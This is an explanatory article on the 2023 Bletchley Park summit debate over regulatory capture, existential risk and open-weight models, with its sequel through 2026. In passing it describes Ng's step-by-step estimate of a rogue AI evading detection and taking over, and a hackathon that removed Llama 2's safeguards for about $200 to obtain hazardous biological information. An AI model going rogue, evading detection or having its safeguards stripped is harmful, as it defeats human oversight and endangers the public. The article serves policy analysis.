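# The argument on X around the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit, November 2023

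## The summit, the week's events and the people who argued

Rishi Sunak's government held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Governments, technology companies and researchers met there to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems. In the days around the summit, some of the best-known people in the field argued with one another on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Elon Musk had owned since October 2022. They disagreed about whether AI might wipe out humanity or escape human control. They also disagreed about whether the companies warning of catastrophe meant it or wanted rules that would keep competitors out.

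### What the summit was for

Officials built the agenda around frontier AI, which the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Their two concerns were that someone might misuse such a model, for instance in a biological or cyber attack, and that people might lose control of an advanced system whose goals did not match their own. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums, such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, saying that work there was already under way. The government said it did not mean to minimise those harms.

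The summit was planned for about 100 participants, and about 150 attended, by the count in the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the British one, 40 companies and industry groups, 46 academic and civil society bodies and seven multilateral organisations. Some US officials and some in Sunak's own ranks thought China's presence was a risk to national security, according to *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, a CNBC story on NBC Chicago's site.

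The summit's choice of subject drew stronger criticism. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, among them the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla, sent Sunak an open letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, set out their argument that the summit was "a closed door event" preoccupied with remote dangers, and that the corporations building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules. The signatories wanted attention for people fired or unfairly profiled for a loan by an algorithm, and for small businesses being squeezed out by a handful of large firms. On X, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, was harsher. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported that Whittaker called the belief in AI as an existential threat a "quasi-religious ideology" that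 large firms used to strengthen their position.

The attendee list supports part of this complaint. It includes no trade union, and UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States. But academic and civil society bodies outnumbered industry ones, and the list included Mozilla's foundation and the AI Now Institute, both connected with the protest letter. It also included Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Stability AI, which all had an interest in keeping AI models freely available. A place on the list is a weak measure of influence, but the government had not simply shut out the critics of the large closed laboratories.

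Not every AI company liked the agenda either. Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, an AI firm also on the list, told an interviewer before the summit that existential risk was distracting public policy from "much more tangible and immediate" risks, DailyAI reported.

### The terms of the argument

*Regulatory capture* is the bending of regulation to serve the firms it regulates, for instance by keeping rivals out. It usually works through the cost of compliance. If a law demands expensive tests or a licence (official permission to train or release a model), a company with billions of dollars can comply, but a university group or a volunteer project may not be able to. The incumbent gains even when the lawmakers mean well. An accusation of capture can be about what companies intend or about what a rule will do, and people on X often switched between the two. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist,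 had used the phrase before the summit. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported his warning that regulating AI research in the name of safety would strengthen the dominant firms.

*Existential risk*, or "x-risk" in many of the posts, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The term excludes harms such as deepfakes and biased hiring software, however serious.

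An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for a new purpose or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Meta's LLaMA was the leading example, while OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their main models private. Most people in this debate said "open source" when they meant open-weight.

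A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one step of arithmetic. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so a government can use it to identify large models before anyone knows what they can do.

### The US executive order

President Joe Biden brought such a threshold into American policy two days before the summit. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies developing powerful general models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents typically use in national emergencies. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly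 on biological sequence data, according to the text in the Federal Register (2023).

A company above the line had to tell the federal government three things:

- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work against attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model had done in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

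Until federal guidance on such tests existed, companies had to hand over the results of any they had already run covering biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster that size running at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

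These were all reporting requirements, and nobody needed a licence to train or release a model. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* concluded that the executive order gave developers paperwork but no real hurdles, and that the industry was being regulated "largely on its own terms".

Press accounts conflict on whether any existing model met the threshold. Platformer wrote that the threshold was higher than the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that existing systems from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all met it, but that the White House expected the rules to apply only to new models. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training computation, so neither outlet could check its account against a company figure. In both accounts, the rules would apply to the next generation of models.

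President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). In June 2026 Trump signed a narrower order on AI and cybersecurity. It asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the arrangement as stopping short of formal licensing.

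### Who was arguing

Three of the main figures in the argument, LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. VentureBeat recalled that they and Andrew Ng had been publicly united in their optimism for years, and that the four remained friends. By October 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun and Ng thought the fear overblown.

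| Person | Post in October 2023 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Meta had built its AI strategy on open-weight models |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | No company post after leaving Google in May 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila, an AI institute | No post at a frontier developer; had earlier advised Microsoft and worked with IBM |
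| Andrew Ng | Teacher at Stanford; co-founder of Google Brain, an AI research group | Ran AI Fund, which builds and backs AI start-ups |
| Max Tegmark | Physicist at MIT; president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk | No post at an AI company |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Google competed with closed models |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | OpenAI sold access to closed models, with Microsoft's backing |
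| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Anthropic sold access to closed models; Google was reportedly investing up to $2 billion |

LeCun said Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were promoting a policy that suited their own companies, but the policy he was defending also suited Meta. Hinton's and Bengio's positions are harder to explain by commercial interest. LeCun has since left Meta, and Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on...*, reported that he had raised $1 billion to pursue a different approach.

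### The two open letters of 2023

Much of the quarrel went back to two public appeals from earlier that year, and people often confused them.

In March Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) listed Musk, Wozniak and Emad Mostaque among the more than 1,100 first signatories. Mostaque ran Stability AI, which released its image models openly, so support for a pause did not come only from people with closed models to protect. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* also named Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

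The second appeal was a single sentence, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May. The Center asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, had signed by the time The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, "but notably not Meta", according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*.

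Bengio signed both the March letter and the May statement. Altman and Hassabis signed only the May statement, although some press accounts, including DailyAI's, list them as supporters of the March pause. That pause would have halted the laboratories' most valuable work. The May statement committed its signatories to no policy, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training models. Someone who believes that Altman and Hassabis called for a pause and then ignored it will judge their sincerity more harshly than the record warrants.

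### From 29 October to 2 November

The argument was already under way when the last week of October began. A few days earlier, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts had urged companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On 27 October, seven frontier developers, including Meta, published their safety policies ahead of the summit.

On Sunday 29 October Tegmark wrote on X that he would love to hear LeCun "make arguments rather than acronyms", and thanked Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, for taking existential risk seriously. LeCun replied the same day that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones lobbying and were attempting regulatory capture. Biden had not yet signed the executive order and the summit's declaration was three days away, so LeCun's accusation was a prediction about where the lobbying would lead.

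Biden signed the order on Monday 30 October, the day the civil society groups released their letter. Around the same time, the Australian Financial Review ran an interview in which Ng said large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source.

Hinton answered Ng on X on Tuesday 31 October, citing his departure from Google as evidence against a "big-tech conspiracy". In another post he mocked the case for open models by comparing them to nuclear weapons. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. The same day, Hassabis rejected LeCun's charge in an interview with CNBC. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement defending openness in AI.

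The summit opened on Wednesday 1 November, and the governments present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint text on the risks of frontier AI. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, it had 28 signatories. On Thursday 2 November a smaller group of governments and the leading developers agreed to state-led testing of new models before release, and the countries attending backed a scientific report on frontier AI, to be led by Bengio. Musk spoke with Sunak that evening, after the summit had closed. The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had reported that Musk would stream the conversation. By then Musk owned X, where the argument was taking place, and had signed the March letter. He had also founded an AI company, xAI, which attended the summit.

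## LeCun's charge of regulatory capture and the replies

### The exchange of 29 October

Tegmark brought up lobbying before LeCun did. In a post on 29 October, he named Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as people whose arguments about existential risk nobody could refute "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun, who worked for Meta and so was a target of the remark, replied that the three executives on Tegmark's list were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment". DailyAI embedded both posts, but its copy of LeCun's breaks off after a few sentences. Other outlets quoted much of the rest, though The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* mistakenly names Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI instead of Amodei.

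LeCun started from the claim that the doomsday scenarios were "preposterous" and that people could build AI systems that were safe and under control. The Decoder explained that his research at Meta concerned a design in which objectives and guardrails would constrain what a system did. Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, quoted him as saying that AI advanced because of "individual people that you and I know", rather than as a force of nature. LeCun argued that those people could choose to build it well, and that a call to regulate research implied they were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

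LeCun also argued that by frightening the public, Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research and development. He warned that if the lobbyists won, governments would regulate open-source AI "out of existence", and a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control the platforms that everyone else used. He expected those platforms to hold all human knowledge and culture, so their owners would control people's "entire digital diet", which would harm democracy and cultural diversity. NBC Chicago quoted his conclusion that the fearmongering would "inevitably" lead to this catastrophe.

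The word "inevitably" is the weak point in the argument, because legislators responding to public fear can still write rules that spare small developers or leave research alone. On 1 November, LeCun himself wrote that regulating products was fine and, for something like driving assistance, necessary. He opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". His ranking of the dangers also depends on his opening claim, since someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone might accept a concentrated industry as the lesser evil.

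### Ng's version

Ng criticised licensing in particular and named no company. He told the Australian Financial Review that two bad ideas, the fear of extinction and the belief in burdensome licences, had together produced a "massively, colossally dumb" set of proposals. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) also reported that he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

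Ng had made the case at more length a few days earlier in his newsletter piece *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023). He wrote that he had sought out people who worried about extinction and found their scenarios "frustratingly vague". In his account, they came down to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. He said that spreading fear earned individuals speaking fees, brought donations to non-profits and won legislators campaign contributions. He added that lobbyists for some large companies were telling governments that large models were dangerous enough to need licences.

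That December he put a number on the risk for the US Senate. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, broke an AI takeover into three steps:

- a leading system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000);
- other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 in 100);
- the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100).

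Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng offered the calculation as an illustration of method and admitted that his assumptions were debatable. Raising each guess tenfold would change the answer to 1 in 10,000. The steps may also be linked, because a system capable enough to go rogue in earnest might be good at avoiding detection too.

### The replies

Hassabis rejected LeCun's charge on CNBC and sorted the risks of AI into three groups. The first was near-term harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and bias. The second was people misusing general-purpose systems, which raised the question of who should have access to them. The third was longer-term, as developers would have to keep artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or surpass people at any task) under control and ensure it pursued the goals they gave it. He wanted to discuss regulation well before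 then, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

Laws take years to write, and the strength of the case for starting early doesn't depend on who makes it. But Hassabis did not address LeCun's main worry, that access to powerful systems would be restricted. Hassabis treated wide access to them as a danger in itself.

Hinton answered Ng by pointing to his own departure from Google. If technology companies had invented the fear to protect their market, it is hard to see why a famous scientist would leave a post at one of them to voice it. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were helping the companies "inadvertently". He thus gave up any claim that the two were part of a scheme, but still held that they were helping the companies.

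Mark Chen of OpenAI argued that people were worried about advanced AI before there were any products that worry could protect. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work and was an early investor in Anthropic, argued that the rules would apply only to firms that already had a lot of capital. Musk said much the same in a reply to Ng that SiliconANGLE quoted, writing that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not from "some startup in a garage".

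Altman, Amodei and Bengio do not seem to have answered LeCun directly that week, and CNBC, DailyAI, Business Insider and VentureBeat quoted no such reply. Bengio had just published a newspaper article about the risks that kept him up at night, but not in response to LeCun. Altman addressed the accusation in a later interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. He said he wanted rules only for "new and untested" work at the frontier, and that regulation that reduced competition would be "a very bad thing", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Amodei gave his fullest answer in 2026.

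The posts conflated three claims that a person could accept or reject separately: that the leaders were lying, that they stood to gain, and that the rules would entrench them whatever they believed.

### Whether the leaders were lying

LeCun came close to accusing other companies of lying. On 31 October he wrote that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". He then backed away, adding that "Lying is a big word that I haven't used" and granting that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried", in a passage VentureBeat reproduced. He thought they were wrong, and that a superiority complex led them to trust themselves with a technology they would deny to the public. Ng's newsletter had also accepted that many of the people who were worried were sincere.

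OpenAI's history supports Chen. The essayist jeanne-s recounts that its founders set it up in 2015, years before it had anything to sell, on the premise that AI was too dangerous to leave to a profit-driven company. This is good evidence of what the founders believed then, but weaker evidence of what motivated the company's lobbyists eight years later.

An email from the court case *Musk v. Altman*, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that Altman did think about shutting rivals out. Writing to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that doing so before Stability AI did would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email is damaging, but it does not fully fit LeCun's account, because Altman proposed to hinder competitors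 through an open release and did not mention safety or regulation.

### Who stood to gain

Rules against open models would have helped the three executives' companies and hurt Meta. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its models to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, like Google's Android for phones, and to earn money from services built on them. It also pointed out that a scientist of LeCun's standing could choose his employer, and that the open strategy may have been his idea.

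Cédric O's case was more awkward because he had been France's digital minister and was now advising Mistral, a French start-up that made language models. In November 2023 France and Germany objected to parts of the EU's AI Act that would place duties on companies building foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) welcomed the objection because the Act's reporting requirements would also apply to organisations that released their code openly.

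Late that month, as negotiations on the Act neared their end, Tegmark and LeCun quarrelled again on X. O joined in and LeCun defended him. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus called O's intervention snide and wrote that O had arguably reversed his position on regulation completely since leaving government. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LeCun, wanted the Act to cover generative AI and declared Tegmark the winner, so his account was not neutral. Still, O, a former minister, was arguing against rules that would bind Mistral, the company he advised. Mistral was also the sort of small challenger that LeCun said such rules would hurt, and O's interest does not make that argument false.

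Cédric O, LeCun and Ng were at least open about their ties to Mistral, Meta and AI Fund, which Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* lists beside their names. If a commercial interest were enough to dismiss an argument, we would have to dismiss theirs along with Altman's. Ng's remark about non-profits raising money from fear would count against Tegmark's institute as well. Readers can use these interests to decide whose factual claims need checking, but not to settle whether a given rule would harm competition.

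### Whether the rules would entrench the large firms

Altman gave his critics a specific target in May 2023, when he proposed at a US Senate hearing that an agency license the development of large models and set tests for them to pass before release. Econlib described this as a barrier to entry, and it could well have been one, since an applicant would have to pay for lawyers and testing before earning any revenue.

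Biden's executive order required only reports, but Ng's Senate statement listed "burdensome reporting requirements" alongside licensing as ways for large companies to "pull up the ladder". Yet he also proposed that duties should grow with the number of people a product reaches, so that a company with 100 million users would have more duties than a start-up with 100. He and the order's defenders agreed that regulators could spare small firms, but disagreed about whether to measure size by users or by computation. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued in the same week that not every safety rule amounted to regulatory capture, and noted that some challengers to the big companies also wanted government to step in.

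A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a test of LeCun's charge. It would have required safety testing of frontier models and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. If the closed laboratories wanted strict rules to lock out competitors, they had reason to support it. jeanne-s records that OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Google and Meta, although OpenAI and Meta had been on opposite sides of the argument on X. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.

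That record is evidence against a joint campaign for tough regulation. But OpenAI could still have been trying to shape the rules in its favor, since a company can also do that by weakening them. It had earlier lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Anthropic had endorsed it, and OpenAI had asked him to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

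The first state laws on frontier AI burden OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta most, and start-ups lightly or not at all, so they have not led to the outcome LeCun called inevitable. His side can fairly claim some of the credit. Ng (2026), in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, wrote that it "took a lot of work to beat back" harsher proposals, and LeCun's forecast may have failed because people acted on his warning.

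The laboratories still disagree over state law. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were backing different versions of a Massachusetts bill. The version Anthropic backed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and allowed civil penalties, while the version OpenAI backed did neither.

### The charge in 2025 and 2026

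LeCun has kept up the accusation, mainly against Anthropic. In November 2025 Anthropic warned of a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. When Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun told him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). LeCun thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to get open models restricted, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation.

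Events since then have supported the warnings about cybersecurity. In a 2026 letter, Ng still complained of lobbyists who used "science-fiction narratives" about extinction, but he said that "this time round, there is actually a legitimate risk", because Anthropic's Mythos model had become so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's prominence also hurt the company. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release.

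After leaving Meta at the end of 2025, LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), based in Paris. It aims to build "world models", which Smith (2025) described as AI systems that understand physics and keep a lasting memory. Its backers include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun also helped start Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would train a shared open model without handing over their data. In remarks reproduced in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said he had tried and failed to interest Meta's leadership in the idea.

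LeCun's departure from Meta gives his view some of the independence that Hinton's gained when he left Google, since he still holds it now that Meta no longer pays him. But he now has his own product to promote. Tech Europe's *The entire industry is digging the same trench* introduced a 2026 Handelsblatt interview in which he called language models a dead end and said he saw no danger in them because he did not consider them intelligent. Investors in AMI are betting that he is right about the dead end. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reported that he told people not to listen to AI chief executives because of their "vested interest" in the products they sell, a caution that also applied to him.

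Amodei answered the charge on X in August 2026, after Sacks repeated it on a podcast. He said Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he pointed to exemptions based on revenue or training cost. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reported Sacks's reply that any AI agency would create long queues of models awaiting approval. Kahn sided with Amodei. He conceded that large restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules more easily than small cafés do, but noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. Amodei's defence works well for laws like SB 53 but less well for the agency he has also called for, which could block unsafe models, because a small company whose model reached the frontier would need the agency's approval too.

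Altman has taken up part of LeCun's complaint. He told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026) that "doomerism" in pursuit of power or control was "really bad", but that blind optimism was bad too.

Hassabis came closest to a concrete design. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that US brokerage firms pay for and that polices them under government supervision. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Models below the frontier, from start-ups or universities for instance, would be exempt. Open and closed frontier models would face the same tests, but developers would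 also have to help fix critical flaws found after release, which is much harder for a company that has released its weights and cannot recall them.

Sacks, the most persistent accuser of Anthropic, thought Hassabis's plan had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Other critics feared a different kind of capture, in which a watchdog goes easy on the companies that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, noted that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, while a consultancy counted at least 13 that qualified. Hassabis's plan would give independent experts a majority on the board, but Bengio still wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory.

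## The dispute over openly released models

LeCun's accusation mattered most to people whose work depended on models they could download. Start-ups, university groups and hobbyists were building on Meta's Llama models, and they wanted to know whether governments that feared catastrophe would still let companies publish model weights.

### The case for openness

Mozilla published its joint statement on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. The signatories conceded that malicious people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They argued that openness would let independent researchers study the harms, help regulators monitor large systems and make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

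Mozilla lists 1,821 signatures on the statement. LeCun and Ng signed, as did three people from Mistral and two from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. People with no model to sell also signed, including Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa and ministers from France and Taiwan. The statement had to be vague to hold such a group together. Its signatories said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so signing did not commit anyone to publishing every model, however capable.

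The argument from scrutiny comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a flaw. It applies less well to AI models, because their weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz glossed over this difference in an early November letter to President Biden about the executive order. LeCun signed the letter, as did the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Press Herald also named Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the heads of Replit and Shopify among the signatories.

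The letter falsely claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the "black box" problem, meaning that researchers could now follow the logic behind a model's conclusions. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues that AI could kill everyone, quotes his reply. Carmack later called the claim "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread the letter. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, also admitted it was untrue.

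Yet that website also describes an experiment that supports a more modest version of the argument. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked one of Meta's small Llama models which number was bigger and looked at which internal signals were strongest as it answered. Some were associated with the September 11 attacks, calendar dates and Bible verses, and in dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the signals for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. They could do this without Meta's help because Meta had published the model's weights.

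A developer can also give chosen researchers access to a closed model's internals, so scrutiny alone does not require publication. The argument from competition does depend on publication, because a start-up can build a business on a model only if it can count on keeping access to it. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) cites research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion that year. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

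Large companies keep some advantages even when models are cheap. A company that downloads a model for free still has to pay someone for the chips to run it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani generally favoured openness in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, but pointed readers to work by Widder, Whittaker and West arguing that openness alone would not break up the concentration of power in the industry.

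LeCun's worry about culture, that a few firms would control everyone's "digital diet", also depends on whether model weights are published. People who have the weights can retrain a model in their own language and keep using it whatever an American supplier decides. That may be part of why ministers signed Mozilla's statement.

Many in the open camp accepted regulation as long as it applied to products. Ng wrote after the executive order that the right place to regulate AI was "at the application layer". Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote on X that someone could mount a gun on a robot dog and have it pick targets by ethnicity, using image-recognition models with fewer than 100 million parameters. A rule about weapons would cover this, but a rule aimed at large language models would not.

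The example works because the robot has one purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has no single application to regulate. Once people can run such a model at home, a government that wanted to police its uses would have to watch the users. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, therefore defended the order's compute threshold as the light-touch option. He argued that nobody could predict a very large model's abilities use by use, so it made sense to ask a few big laboratories for tests and disclosures and leave everyone else alone.

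### The case against release

A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it or switch the model off, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Removing a published model's safeguards can also be cheap. In 2023 participants in an MIT hackathon found that about $200 was enough to strip them from Llama 2. The model then gave out hazardous biological information, though critics objected that the information was already public.

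That objection does not remove the worry, because a model that explains scattered technical papers to a novice may help someone who could never have understood them alone. But Katie Link of Hugging Face argued on X that difficult, slow and expensive laboratory work, not a lack of information, held such people back. To settle this, researchers would have to compare people who had the model with people who had only a search engine, and repeat the comparison as models improved.

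Hinton mocked the claim that openness makes technology safer by joking that the world should then open-source nuclear weapons too. As a description of the models available in 2023, the comparison was badly exaggerated, because a bomb has hardly any peaceful use, while people used Llama 2 for ordinary writing and programming. Andreessen Horowitz's partners were still complaining about the comparison two years later in *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025).

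The comparison is stronger as a warning about future models, and one difference between the two technologies even supports Hinton's argument. States limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Copying a file takes almost no effort, so an open model can be reliably controlled only before its release. Narayanan and his co-authors instead wanted governments to defend the likely targets, for example by making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers. Such screening would also work against people who don't use AI, but it helps only with dangers that someone has foreseen.

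### Whether anyone had proposed a ban

Biden's order did not restrict the release of model weights. Narayanan and colleagues found no licensing or liability provisions in it and judged it good news for openness on balance. Narayanan had signed Mozilla's statement, so he had no reason to play down a threat to open models. He and his colleagues would have been alarmed by a law making developers liable for everything people did with their models, which they said "would amount to a ban on releasing model weights". They said the same of a requirement to watermark all output, since users can remove a watermarking feature from a model they control.

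Some reactions on X misdescribed the order. Bindu Reddy, head of Abacus.AI, wrote that it essentially banned fully open models with more than 10 billion parameters, partly because companies had to report how they protected their models' weights. But a company could comply by reporting that it had published the weights. Suhail Doshi, founder of Playground AI, pledged at least $100,000 to a lawsuit against any agency that tried to carry out the order.

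The more careful critics worried about what the executive order would lead to. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, noted in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* that the order's definition of a risky model covered models with "tens of billions of parameters" that someone could easily modify to do dangerous things. Sinofsky thought existing models already fitted much of that description, and feared that officials would use it against open models, as the US government had once treated encryption software as a munition. Others argued more generally that reporting rules tend to grow.

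They had some grounds for this, because other people had proposed much stricter rules. Narayanan and his co-authors listed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licences and liability, and a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that recommended both and, in some cases, recommended against releasing models at all. Altman had also called for licensing, which Axios (2024) described as a "red flag" for open-source developers.

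A group of Chinese and Western scientists went further still in a joint statement issued around the time of the summit. Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the Western signatories, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the Chinese. They recommended three measures that bore directly on open models:

- governments should require registration for the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain level of capability, "including open-source copies and derivatives";
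- developers of the most advanced models should show regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross agreed red lines;
- if a system did cross one, someone should be able to shut it down at once, along with every copy.

The order asked a handful of developers for reports, while the scientists' plan would have required a student who downloaded and altered a sufficiently powerful model to register. The plan's shutdown requirement was harsher, because no developer can promise to switch off copies that strangers hold. The scientists did not call for a ban on open models, and their rules would not have applied to weaker ones, but it is hard to see how anyone could have published the weights of a model above the threshold and complied. LeCun was therefore right that serious people wanted rules that would prevent the open release of frontier models. But the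 best-known signatories were academics, not the company heads he had accused of lobbying for such rules.

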